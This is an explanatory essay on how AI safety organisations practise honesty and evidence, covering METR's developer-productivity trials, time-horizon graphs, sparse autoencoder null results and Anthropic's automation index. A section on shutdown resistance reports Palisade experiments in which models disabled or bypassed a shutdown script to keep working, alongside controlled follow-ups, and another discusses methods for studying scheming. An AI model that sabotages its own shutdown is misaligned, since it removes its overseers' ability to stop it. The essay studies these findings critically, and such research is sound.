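# How AI safety organisations practise honesty, open-mindedness and evidence in research

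## AI safety organisations and the research values they state

AI safety organisations study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence and how to reduce them. Some measure what the newest models can do, such as the length of software tasks a model can complete alone. Others test whether a model deceives the people overseeing it, or build safeguards against misuse. Researchers do this work at the companies that build the most capable models (frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta), at outside organisations that examine those models, and in government. Philanthropic funders pay for much of it.

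Many of these organisations publish a list of values for their staff. The lists tend to share the same values, such as seeking the truth, admitting mistakes and changing your mind when the evidence changes. Scientists in any field would accept these values, but more depends on them in AI safety because outsiders often cannot repeat the research or see the data behind it.

### Five kinds of organisation

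A company safety team works inside a frontier developer. OpenAI's job advertisement *Researcher, Trustworthy AI* describes the Safety Systems team as responsible for making sure the company can deploy its best models safely. Outsiders rarely get as close to the models as such a team does, but the developer also pays the team, sometimes partly in shares. Anthropic's *Shape how AI meets the world* tells applicants that the company offers equity as well as salary. A researcher may therefore lose money if their finding delays a product.

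Outside evaluators test a developer's models or safeguards without being part of that developer. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that studies AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Donations provide most of its funding, and it has taken none from AI companies, but it makes heavy use of free model access that they provide and so depends on their cooperation. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that METR competes with AI companies for researchers, that fundraising limits its hiring as pay at those companies rises, and that it is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

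Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which means pursuing hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. It generally asks the organisations that commission its work to pay a market rate (Apollo Research, *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, 2025). In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, because it expected to struggle to meet demand as a non-profit (Apollo Research, 2026). It now has investors and is building a separate arm to sell safety products, while philanthropists still fund part of its research and governance work.

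Britain's AI Security Institute is an example of a government institute. The state funds it, and it reports priority access to leading models. It also signs agreements with developers, such as the research memorandum it announced with Google DeepMind. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (the body's earlier name), UK ministers argued that only governments can run evaluations on national security questions, since these require very sensitive knowledge. The institute's own website lists it under the science department, but its GOV.UK entry lists it under the Cabinet Office, so its exact place in government is a little unclear.

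Research non-profits vary more. The Center for AI Safety, in San Francisco, combines research with advocacy. Its president, Devin Kim, was previously a leader at xAI, a frontier developer, and his appointment, announced in *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President*, shows how people move around the field. ERA runs a fellowship for people entering AI safety research. Organisations like these generally depend on grants and donations, and they work with publicly available models unless a company offers them more access.

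The last group is funders. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, makes grants for AI safety work among other causes. The OpenAI Foundation, which has ties to an AI developer, plans to invest at least $1 billion over a year in areas that include resilience to AI risks and curing diseases. Funders have less need for access to models, but they need frank reports from grantees, who have an obvious reason to report success.

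These groups overlap. The AI Security Institute, for example, donates to METR and funds 60 research projects on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend.

### What they say they value

Apollo Research's *Careers at Apollo* lists truth-seeking first among five values, which also include a strong feedback culture. Apollo tells applicants that a scientific mindset means staying open to alternative explanations and not "overfitting to a preferred conclusion". OpenAI states a similar value, humility, in *Develop safe, beneficial AI systems*, and explains it as recognising the limits of one's knowledge and the possibility of being wrong. Under an operating principle called "Update quickly", OpenAI also tells staff to start with a hypothesis and change approach as information comes in.

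Coefficient Giving accepts in its *Operating Values* that even its basic assumptions about philanthropy, philosophy or how the world works may be mistaken, and it welcomes an honest account of its performance even if the account is unflattering. The older text from Open Philanthropy was blunter, praising people who accept whatever is true even when suppressing information about failure would make their work look better. The present wording keeps the principle but no longer mentions suppression, which is a pity because that is the temptation a grantmaker's staff will face.

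ERA asks new fellows to read its values document and to challenge it "once (not if!)" they see a way to improve it. It also asks fellows to share their uncertainties and document their mistakes, and advises anyone unsure how open to be with colleagues to be twice as open as comes naturally.

METR says its highest priority is that its assessments of companies are accurate and impartial. This sets a standard for what METR produces, whereas Apollo and OpenAI describe the kind of person they want. It is easier to hold someone to a standard for their work, because a critic can point to an error in an assessment but would struggle to prove that a researcher lacked humility.

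Anthropic's recruitment page lists seven principles for its staff. Honesty appears in "Be helpful, honest, and harmless", which Anthropic explains in terms of how colleagues treat each other: they should communicate kindly and directly, and assume good intentions in a disagreement. Under "Do the simple thing that works", Anthropic says it takes an empirical approach to problems, though its main advice there is to prefer simple methods. None of the seven deals with reporting an unwelcome result. Companies also set out their standards elsewhere, so this omission shows little beyond what Anthropic chose to tell applicants.

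Several of these organisations also list speed as a value. Apollo wants staff to move quickly and iterate constantly. Coefficient Giving prefers a rough solution that gets most of the benefit to a costly, polished one. ERA wants people to make reversible decisions "in hours, not weeks", and calls for urgency in research too. There is a good case for speed when the subject of study changes every few months. But it also conflicts with truth-seeking in everyday work, because rerunning an experiment or looking for a rival explanation takes time. The lists give little guidance on which value should take priority.

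### Three meanings of honesty

An organisation that promises honesty may mean several things. The least demanding is not lying, which is at least part of Apollo's commitment to communicate its findings truthfully and accurately. The second is volunteering bad news, as in ERA's request that fellows document their mistakes or Open Philanthropy's remark about suppressed failures. The third is stating how unsure one is. Coefficient Giving calls this calibration and asks staff to say what they believe, how confident they are, and why someone might reasonably disagree.

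An organisation can meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, if a safeguard fails two of five tests and the company reports only the other three, every sentence in the report may be true even though it omits the failures. If the company instead publishes all five results and concludes that the safeguard "works" after trying each attack only a handful of times, it has disclosed the failures but still claimed more than it knows.

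In its strict sense, "calibration" means the match between how confident people say they are and how often they are right. Of the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance, about 70% happen. Open Philanthropy noted that it used the word more broadly. Someone can express doubt clearly in every memo and still be badly calibrated in the strict sense, and this can only be detected from a record of their past predictions.

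Anthropic uses "honest" in another sense in the constitution for its Claude models, where it wants the models to be honest as part of being ethical. This applies to what Claude tells people, not to how the company's researchers report their results.

### When a value becomes a practice

Any organisation can put "truth-seeking" on its careers page. It practises that value when its people are bound by a rule, follow it even when doing so disadvantages them, and leave a record that outsiders can check. Following a rule that is always convenient doesn't show what people will do under pressure. Without a record, outsiders have only the organisation's word that anyone followed the rule.

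In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), promised in *Our principles* that the company would be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". This rule is specific enough to break. It binds the whole company, though Altman did not name anyone responsible for announcing changes. Keeping the promise would sometimes be difficult, since some changes are awkward to explain.

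The promise is hard to check because the record of changes is incomplete. Euronews (2026) compared Altman's post with OpenAI's 2018 charter, in which the company pledged to "always diligently act to minimise conflicts of interest" among employees and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit. Altman's post omits this pledge without explanation, so readers cannot tell whether OpenAI has dropped it or still regards it as in force. Altman did explain one change of mind, saying that he now considers the company's early nervousness about releasing GPT-2 misplaced. But outsiders had to compare the two documents to find the missing pledge. A dated list of changes, with a reason and a named person responsible for each, would bring the promise much closer to a practice.

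### Why readers have to rely on these values

Most sciences use peer review, in which a journal editor sends a new paper to independent specialists, who look for errors and can recommend against publication. Reviewers miss plenty of mistakes, but they have no stake in the work. Much AI safety research is published without peer review, as blog posts, preprints or company reports. There are exceptions, such as the AI Security Institute's study of how AI models persuade people, which appeared in the journal *Science*. Researchers have a fair reason to publish directly, because journals are slow and a finding about a model may be out of date before the review is finished. Their work then needs some other check for errors. The UK government noted that developers may do their own safety research, but to "no common standard in quality or consistency".

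A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, risks and safeguards. The developer writes the card and usually runs most of the tests reported in it.

Outsiders also lack the evidence to check the findings themselves. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the models' raw chains of thought, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. The public has access to neither. Published reports may also have information redacted, usually because a company calls it confidential. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers have to take METR's word for this, though METR has at least made a claim that could later be proved false.

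*Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements. METR had no right to share its findings outside the companies, lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation, and did not want people to say that it had "audited" the models. In November 2026, by contrast, Apollo Research described a pilot in which six evaluators spend four months with OpenAI, covering training, testing and the company's internal use of its models, with public reports to follow. Embedded evaluators like these work inside the developer but belong to an outside organisation.

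The results also matter commercially because they inform decisions about release. Company safety teams exist partly to inform those decisions, and METR publishes so that governments and companies can make better ones, although its early pilots carried no formal expectation of influencing a launch. When a test result can delay a product, the people who run the test may have a conflict of interest, meaning a financial, career or personal stake that could bias their judgement. Having a conflict is not misconduct, and the usual remedies are disclosure, which lets readers allow for the stake, and recusal, which takes the person off the decision. Conflicts are hard to avoid in a small field. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many of its staff have close personal ties to organisations that benefit from its grants.

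### How to read an experiment

Some knowledge of research methods helps readers judge whether an organisation has lived up to its values. Suppose a team wants to know whether a written warning makes a model cheat less on programming tasks. In a randomised trial, the team lets chance decide which attempts get the warning. Otherwise someone might unintentionally give the warning mostly on easy tasks, where the model has less reason to cheat anyway. With enough randomly assigned attempts, the two groups should differ in little except the warning.

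Say the model cheats in 30 of 100 attempts without the warning and in 20 of 100 with it. The warning appears to cut cheating by 10 percentage points, but a fresh set of 200 attempts would give a somewhat different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true effect in about 95 of every 100 studies. Here the standard formula gives a margin of

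1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 100) ≈ 0.12,

or 12 points either way. The interval therefore runs from about −2 to 22 points. Since it includes zero, the team cannot rule out that the warning does nothing. If the rates stayed the same with 1,000 attempts in each group, the interval would shrink to roughly 6 to 14 points, and the team could claim an effect with some confidence.

Preregistration means writing down the question, the measurements and the planned analysis, and filing a dated copy, before collecting any data. It guards against reporting only the results that look good, a mistake honest people often make. A team testing whether a warning reduces ten kinds of bad behaviour may find that one of them improved and write the paper about that one. If the warning had no effect and the ten measurements were independent, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold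 for statistical significance by luck is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A team that has preregistered can still explore its data for surprises, but readers can see which results it predicted and which it found afterwards.

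## Testing claims in ways that could prove them wrong

An organisation can fairly call a claim evidence-backed if its study could have contradicted the claim and the researchers would have published that result too. Such a study needs a prediction recorded beforehand, a comparison condition, a test of rival explanations, and a commitment to report the result either way. Preregistration records the prediction and makes an unpublished result easier to notice, but it doesn't replace a comparison condition. A team may correctly predict that programmers will finish a project in a month with an AI assistant and still not know whether the programmers would have finished in three weeks without it.

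### METR's trial of AI coding tools

In 2025 METR tested whether AI tools make experienced programmers faster. This matters for safety because a large speedup in programming could also speed up AI development. Earlier experiments had found gains of 21% and 56%, but on artificial tasks. Other studies measured lines of code or number of contributions, which can rise without anyone getting more done, since AI tools tend to write longer code.

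In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) timed 16 developers doing real work. They recruited the developers through METR's professional networks and by approaching active contributors to popular open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to write. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on theirs for an average of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour.

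Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, ideally taking no more than two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, developers could choose any tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. When AI wasn't allowed, they had to work without generative AI. They usually recorded their screens and reported the time they spent on each task, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for. Because the developers defined their tasks before the coin flip, nobody could make AI look more productive by splitting one job into three.

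Becker and colleagues also asked people with no part in the trial to predict its result. They described the design to 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning, and offered them up to $50 or $100 depending on how close their predictions were. The economists expected AI to cut completion time by 39%, and the machine learning experts expected 38%. The developers' forecasts implied a cut of 24%. These forecasts made it hard to claim afterwards that the result was obvious.

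Becker and colleagues defined the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI not allowed) − 1,

so that a negative value means AI saved time. Across 246 tasks they estimated S at 0.19. A task that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes when the developer could use it. After the study, the same developers estimated that AI had made them 20% faster.

In a later update, METR (2026) gave the confidence interval for the slowdown as 2% to 39%. The data therefore support the direction of the effect better than its size. They are consistent with a true slowdown of 5% but not with a speedup of 20%, so the developers were probably wrong about their own experience. The developers' forecasts of how long individual tasks would take correlated reasonably well with the actual times (about 0.6), so they weren't bad at estimating in general, but they got the effect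 of AI backwards.

The raw averages show a larger slowdown, of 34%. Random assignment happened to give the AI group slightly harder tasks, judging by the developers' forecasts, and the statistical model corrects for this. Becker and colleagues reported the smaller, corrected figure as their main result and found a similar slowdown with other methods.

Becker and colleagues then looked for reasons to doubt the result by examining 21 factors that might explain it. To check whether developers had cheated by using AI when they shouldn't, the team reviewed 54 recordings and found only three cases. The unfamiliar editor did not seem to be the cause either, since developers who used a similar editor in both conditions were still 24% slower with AI. The evidence counted against six factors and supported five, including the developers' deep knowledge of their own code and the unreliability of the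 AI, since developers accepted less than 44% of its suggestions. The other ten remained unclear. The team warned that the study was too small for firm conclusions about any single factor.

Sixteen people is a small sample, and they all knew when they were using AI. The main measure was also the time they reported spending, although METR could check some of it against the recordings. Becker and colleagues limited their claim to experienced developers working on large, familiar projects with the tools of early 2025, and said that AI might well help people starting a new project or working in unfamiliar code.

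### Why METR changed the design

One of the ten unclear factors was that heavy users of AI might have been less willing to take part, and this became the main problem in the follow-up. METR began this second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories.

| Trial | Developers | Change in completion time with AI | Confidence interval |
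|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The second trial points towards a speedup, but both of its intervals include zero. METR also considers the estimates unreliable, for reasons the intervals don't capture. More developers than before refused to do half their work without AI, even for pay. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One told METR that "my head's going to explode" if they did too much the old way. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

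Randomisation can't correct for the tasks that developers keep back, because it only makes the comparison fair among the tasks they submit. Suppose a developer's tasks all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%, but if the developer submits only the tasks where AI makes no difference, even a perfectly run trial will find no saving.

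METR concluded that its figures were probably a lower bound, and that developers in early 2026 were likely gaining more from AI than a year earlier, though its data were "only very weak evidence" for how much more. Timing had also become harder, because some developers ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which it accepts probably made the selection worse. It could have avoided this, because paying people a third as much while asking them to give up a tool they relied on was always likely to drive away the keenest AI users.

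Each replacement design has a drawback. METR could run shorter, more intensive trials at higher pay, but each hour of data would cost more. It could set every developer the same tasks so that nobody could withhold any, but the trial would lose the realism that distinguished the first one. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers could then no longer be selective about tasks, but more of them might refuse to join, and a study of the same size would be less likely to detect a real effect.

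METR published the data from both trials, so others can test how much the selection matters. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outsider's attempt to do this, deliberately uses assumptions that favour large speedups. It arrives at a 20% speedup but explicitly does not present this as a best guess.

METR returned to surveys in May 2026 with one on how AI affects the speed and value of people's work. METR (2026) called surveys "a flawed but useful complement" to other evidence, because respondents struggle to answer complicated numerical questions accurately. METR's own trial is among the best evidence of this problem.

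### Scheming and the ape-language experiments

Scheming is harder to test for than the outcome METR measured in minutes, because researchers have to infer from a model's behaviour whether it is pursuing a hidden goal. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a paper by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1970s to find out whether apes could master human language. It says the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to their animals, relied too heavily on anecdote and description, and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for. The paper argues that research on scheming risks the same mistakes.

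For example, a chimpanzee makes the sign for "banana" and its trainer gives it a banana. The chimpanzee may be using a word, or it may have learned that this movement brings food. Both explanations fit a film of the event, and would still fit a hundred more films. To tell which is right, the trainer needs a control, such as a situation where the sign would be correct but brings no reward.

A transcript in which a model appears to deceive its user shows that the behaviour can happen, but not how often it happens or whether the model would have written much the same text with no goal at stake. A descriptive study reports what the model did, whereas in a controlled study researchers change one feature of the situation, such as whether the model has anything to gain, and check whether the behaviour changes too.

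Word choice can make an explanation look like a description. If researchers write that a model "wanted" to avoid detection, they have already explained its behaviour, whereas "the model deleted the log file" leaves the explanation open. Similarly, without a theory that sets out in advance what would count as scheming, researchers can fit almost any odd output to the idea afterwards.

One well-documented case is enough to show that a model can disable a safeguard, and it would be a mistake to wait for a large controlled study before telling anyone. Words for mental states can also be a convenient shorthand, since people say that a chess program "wants" to control the centre without believing that it has feelings. But neither point supports the claim that models have a general tendency to scheme, which needs controls because it is about frequency and cause.

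### Two explanations for shutdown resistance

A dispute about shutdown shows what such controls can achieve. Palisade Research, which studies risky behaviour in AI models, gave models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, each model received a notice that its next request for a problem would trigger a script to shut down the machine. Some disabled or bypassed the script and carried on with the maths.

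A model that resists being shut down may value staying switched on, or it may just be trying to finish its work after receiving two conflicting instructions. Both explanations predict the same transcript, so repeating the original experiment would not show which is correct.

Researchers on Google DeepMind's interpretability team therefore changed the conditions. If the conflict between instructions was responsible, resistance should vanish once the prompt made clear which instruction took priority. If the model had a drive to survive, some resistance should remain, especially when the threat was greater. They first warned Gemini 2.5 Pro that a shutdown message might appear and that it must comply, and it did so in 84% of 1,000 attempts. When they added that allowing shutdown took precedence over everything else, it complied in all 1,000. It did so again when they told it that it would be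 wiped and replaced by a newer model. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 of their attempts too. When the team removed the conflict by moving the shutdown request to after the maths was finished, all three models complied every time.

These percentages are not comparable with Palisade's because the two teams scored models differently. The DeepMind team counted a model as compliant only if it requested the next problem straight away, so a model that first looked through some files counted as a failure. Palisade counted only successful sabotage. Even if a model resists zero times in 1,000 independent attempts, its true rate of resistance could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. The DeepMind researchers accepted that resistance might reappear with more attempts or in a modified set-up.

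Palisade had meanwhile tried clearer instructions, including one that allowing shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Resistance fell, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still disabled the shutdown script. This result is Palisade's strongest evidence against the DeepMind account, because that instruction is hard to call ambiguous. The DeepMind researchers then tested Palisade's wording in their own environment. It worked less well than their own wording, which also told the model to keep requesting problems. They took this as further evidence that small changes in wording have large effects, and that the set-up is therefore too noisy to detect a mild preference for survival.

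Palisade later published a larger study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. It confirms that the strength and clarity of the instruction to allow shutdown affect whether models obey it. Oddly, models were less likely to obey when the instruction was in the system prompt, which normally contains the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Unclear wording alone would not obviously lead to this difference.

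Part of the disagreement is about which hypothesis is being tested. Some readers of the DeepMind analysis objected that the behaviour can be explained without a survival drive. A model with almost any task has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't finish the task once it is off. Theorists call this instrumental convergence, and on this view Palisade's models did what the theory predicts, even if a firm instruction can override it. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the override matters a great deal, because if people can set a model's priorities in plain language, the worst outcomes become easier to prevent. The experiments can't settle that argument, but they do give good evidence that, in this set-up, the models were not pursuing self-preservation for its own sake.

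*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) distinguishes the claim that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations from the claim that future systems will resist when the result would be an existential catastrophe. Palisade's data support the first claim, but the second requires a much larger inference. The paper also suggests reading most of Palisade's results for 12 of the 13 models as evidence against widespread resistance.

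Google DeepMind makes Gemini, so it has a stake in the answer. But the team described its test conditions and also tested a competitor's models, and anyone with access to the models can repeat the tests. Palisade released its transcripts and later its code. Checking had become easy enough by December 2025 that a participant in a BlueDot training programme could take on a replication as a one-week project.

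### A null result that changed a team's priorities

The same DeepMind team also published evidence against a method it had spent time developing, the sparse autoencoder. This is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger model. It rewrites that activity as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or an intention, which would let them read off what the model is representing.

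Many studies had judged sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by whether their features looked meaningful. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues asked whether SAEs were useful for a practical job, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They tested detectors on new kinds of jailbreak, prompts that try to get round a model's safeguards. They expected the method to do well because a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data, and so should cope better with unfamiliar jailbreaks.

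The team compared the sparse autoencoders with a linear probe, a much simpler detector that takes a weighted sum of the model's raw activity. The probe performed almost perfectly, and the sparse autoencoders did worse. The team announced that it was giving fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority for now because of this result and parallel work.

Without the probe for comparison, the team might have reported that sparse autoencoders could detect harmful intent fairly well, which would have been true but misleading. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem. Sparse autoencoders looked promising for several uses, such as spotting poor-quality data, until the researchers found simple alternatives that did about as well.

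The agreement between the two projects is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. A separate group, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), later built artificial data whose true features they knew, and found that sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of them (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*). Kantamneni and colleagues still accept that the method may be useful for other tasks. A member of the DeepMind team said the team changed direction because of other failed applications and known technical faults, as well as the detection experiment.

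Null results like this one often stay unpublished. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* notes that few negative findings about the method had appeared, although many groups were working on it. The DeepMind team did not think its results would make a good paper, so it posted them informally. This was sensible, because a rough account could reach other researchers in time to save them some work, and a polished one might never have appeared. The result was also fairly easy for a company to release, because it reflected badly on a research technique and not on a product.

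### Evidence that only its producer can check

Other researchers could repeat the probe comparison or reanalyse METR's data, but some questions can't be checked this way because the evidence exists only inside a company. One is how much AI contributes to building new AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot answer this question. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by researchers outside Anthropic (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), similarly warns that benchmarks may not reflect how far companies have automated their work in practice, and proposes other measures to track it.

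In September 2026 Anthropic published its own measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. In *AI is now building AI*, Raj explains the scale, which comes from the research organisation Epoch AI and runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3 ("collaborates"), AI does large chunks of a task under close human direction. At AL4 ("leads"), it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that more than 90% of the work had reached at least AL3. None had reached AL5.

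According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic drew on internal records such as Slack messages for the index, which it regards as a prototype. Anthropic used its own models to rate the records. This is a practical way to sort through a vast number of them, but it meant Claude was in effect grading itself, and outsiders can't repeat the ratings because they can't see the records.

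The difference between AL3 and AL4 is a matter of judgement. Suppose a researcher asks Claude in two sentences to run an experiment, then corrects its code twice. One rater might call that collaboration, while another might say that Claude led. A consistently generous rater would inflate the figures for both February and August, but the rise between them might still be real. If the rating model or the way staff kept records changed between those months, the rise would be in doubt. Anthropic could test this by having people rate a random sample without seeing the model's ratings, and publishing how often the two sets of ratings agreed. It plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor key measurements.

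Surveying staff is no substitute for testing a claim in a way that could prove it wrong. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section of an Anthropic risk report on automated research and decided that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other criticisms, METR thought a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

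METR later examined Anthropic's internal data and published its assessment in November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Benchmark scores suggested that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The two figures measure different things, since a faster programmer doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount, but METR also treated the staff estimates as very weak evidence. METR's own estimate is better founded, though readers can't fully check it either. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful.

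In an independent study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but not yet published, so the agents could not look up the answers. Each paper's authors then graded the agents' work. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the research questions.

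Two papers are too few to support a general rate. The graders had also spent months on their own answers and may have undervalued a different approach. But Kirgis and colleagues chose a test that the agents could fail, left the grading to people who had not built the agents, and put their materials online.

The study's result is compatible with Anthropic's index. The agents in the study had to work alone on open-ended questions, whereas Claude can "lead" a task while a person supervises, and someone else may have chosen the task. If most of the 26% is engineering, the two findings are easy to reconcile. Anthropic could show whether it is by publishing separate figures for engineering and for choosing and interpreting experiments.

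## Reporting findings accurately to different readers

A careful experiment can still leave people with a false belief, because most will see only a headline or a graph. METR faced this problem in July 2025, when its trial found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI. The following month, METR published notes on how it chose to present the result.

Researchers can go wrong by reporting only the conclusion they think readers should draw. This protects people in a hurry from misunderstanding the study, but only if the researchers are right about what it means. METR's staff had a particular reason to be careful, because many of them believed that AI was advancing quickly and worried that humanity was unprepared. They could easily have treated the slowdown in their study as an oddity. If they were overestimating AI, playing down the slowdown would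 have hidden the evidence that could correct them.

Researchers can report exactly what they observed and leave the interpretation to the reader. This keeps their own views out of the report, but a manager with two minutes to read it must then work out whether a finding about 16 programmers applies to her company, and she may well get it wrong.

METR also considered publishing no short summaries, since any summary leaves something out. It decided against this because people find summaries useful, and if METR doesn't write them, someone who knows less about the study will. Its working rule is to give the most accurate description it can at every length, from one sentence to the full paper, so a writer can't simply cut the caveats to save space. Even in a ten-word title, a few words should probably go to the most important limitation.

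### Choosing a title for METR's graph

METR expected people to share the trial's main graph widely, and thought many would look at nothing else. It first considered giving the graph the paper's title, which begins "Measuring the Impact". But that title names only the topic, and METR thought readers would supply their own finding. So the graph's title had to state a result, and METR had two candidates.

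"Developers Overestimate Speedup" had the stronger statistical support. The confidence interval for the slowdown almost reached zero but was far from the speedup the developers believed they had experienced. If AI had made no difference to their speed, the slowdown claim would be wrong, but the developers would still have overestimated the speedup. METR also expected the gap between belief and performance to appear in more settings than the slowdown, which might disappear with newer models or different ways of working.

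However, someone reading that title could easily conclude that AI had helped the developers, just less than they thought. "AI Slows Down Developers" reported what METR had measured. METR was confident in the trial's internal validity, meaning it had measured the effect correctly for these developers and tasks, and thought "overestimate" understated the slowdown. The result was also in some tension with METR's earlier research on AI's rapid progress, and METR took this as another reason to state the result clearly.

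METR chose to lead with the slowdown. It started with "AI Slows Down Developers" and added as much context as would fit in the title and subtitle, including the developers' experience, the size and complexity of their projects, and the number of developers and tasks. In the paper, Becker and colleagues captioned their version of the graph with the overestimate first, followed by the slowdown.

This was the right decision, because an organisation that picks the gentler of two true titles whenever a result contradicts its earlier work will gradually give the public a biased picture, even if every sentence it publishes is true.

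The added context didn't prevent exaggeration, though. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), which first appeared in the New York Times, reports that sceptics seized on the trial as proof that the AI coding revolution was mostly hype. It also reports that METR later put the real effect at probably about a 20% speedup. METR was much less definite in its update and could not rule out that AI made no difference.

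METR chose the title based on its own judgement of how people would react. It could test that judgement fairly cheaply by showing each title to randomly chosen readers and asking them, for example, whether AI would slow down a beginner starting a new project.

### What a time horizon measures

METR chose which details to add based partly on how people had received an earlier paper. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

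Kwa and colleagues put together 170 tasks. One of the shortest asks which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person about three seconds, while one of the longer ones asks for a program that tests trading strategies to run 30 times faster, which takes about eight hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks so that the team could time them, and the researchers estimated the times for 21 others. AI models then attempted each task about eight times, with a program scoring the results. For each model, the team fitted a curve that can be written as

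P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and the chance of success is 50%.

A model can fail at tasks shorter than its time horizon and succeed at longer ones. For OpenAI's o3, the horizon h, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, was about 110 minutes. The task length at which models succeed 80% of the time was roughly five times shorter than h. That would be 22 minutes for o3 and would make β, the steepness of the curve, about 0.86. On the same curve, o3 would still have a 22% chance of succeeding at a task that takes a person eight hours.

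GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. From then until early 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, and this trend made the graph famous.

### How readers misread the graph

Many people thought the trend applied to every kind of task. In its notes on communication, METR wrote that it had felt comfortable making claims only about software tasks that a program can score. The paper discusses this limit at length, but METR wished it had been clearer elsewhere, such as in the blog post announcing the result.

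The wording of METR's blog post *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) helps explain how it misled people. The opening summary mentions software tasks, but in the conclusion METR leaves out this limit and predicts that if the trend continues to the end of the decade, AI systems "will be capable of autonomously carrying out month-long projects". The post's title doesn't mention software either, although the paper's title now does.

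In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and Ernest Davis praise the paper's care but criticise METR's blog and tweets for dropping the paper's qualifications. They give the example of someone who looked at such graphs and predicted that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest cognitive tasks that take over an hour.

Later measurements showed that time horizons depend heavily on the type of task. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, although they were growing at similar rates. A model with a two-hour horizon for programming might therefore manage only one to three minutes of work that involves clicking through websites.

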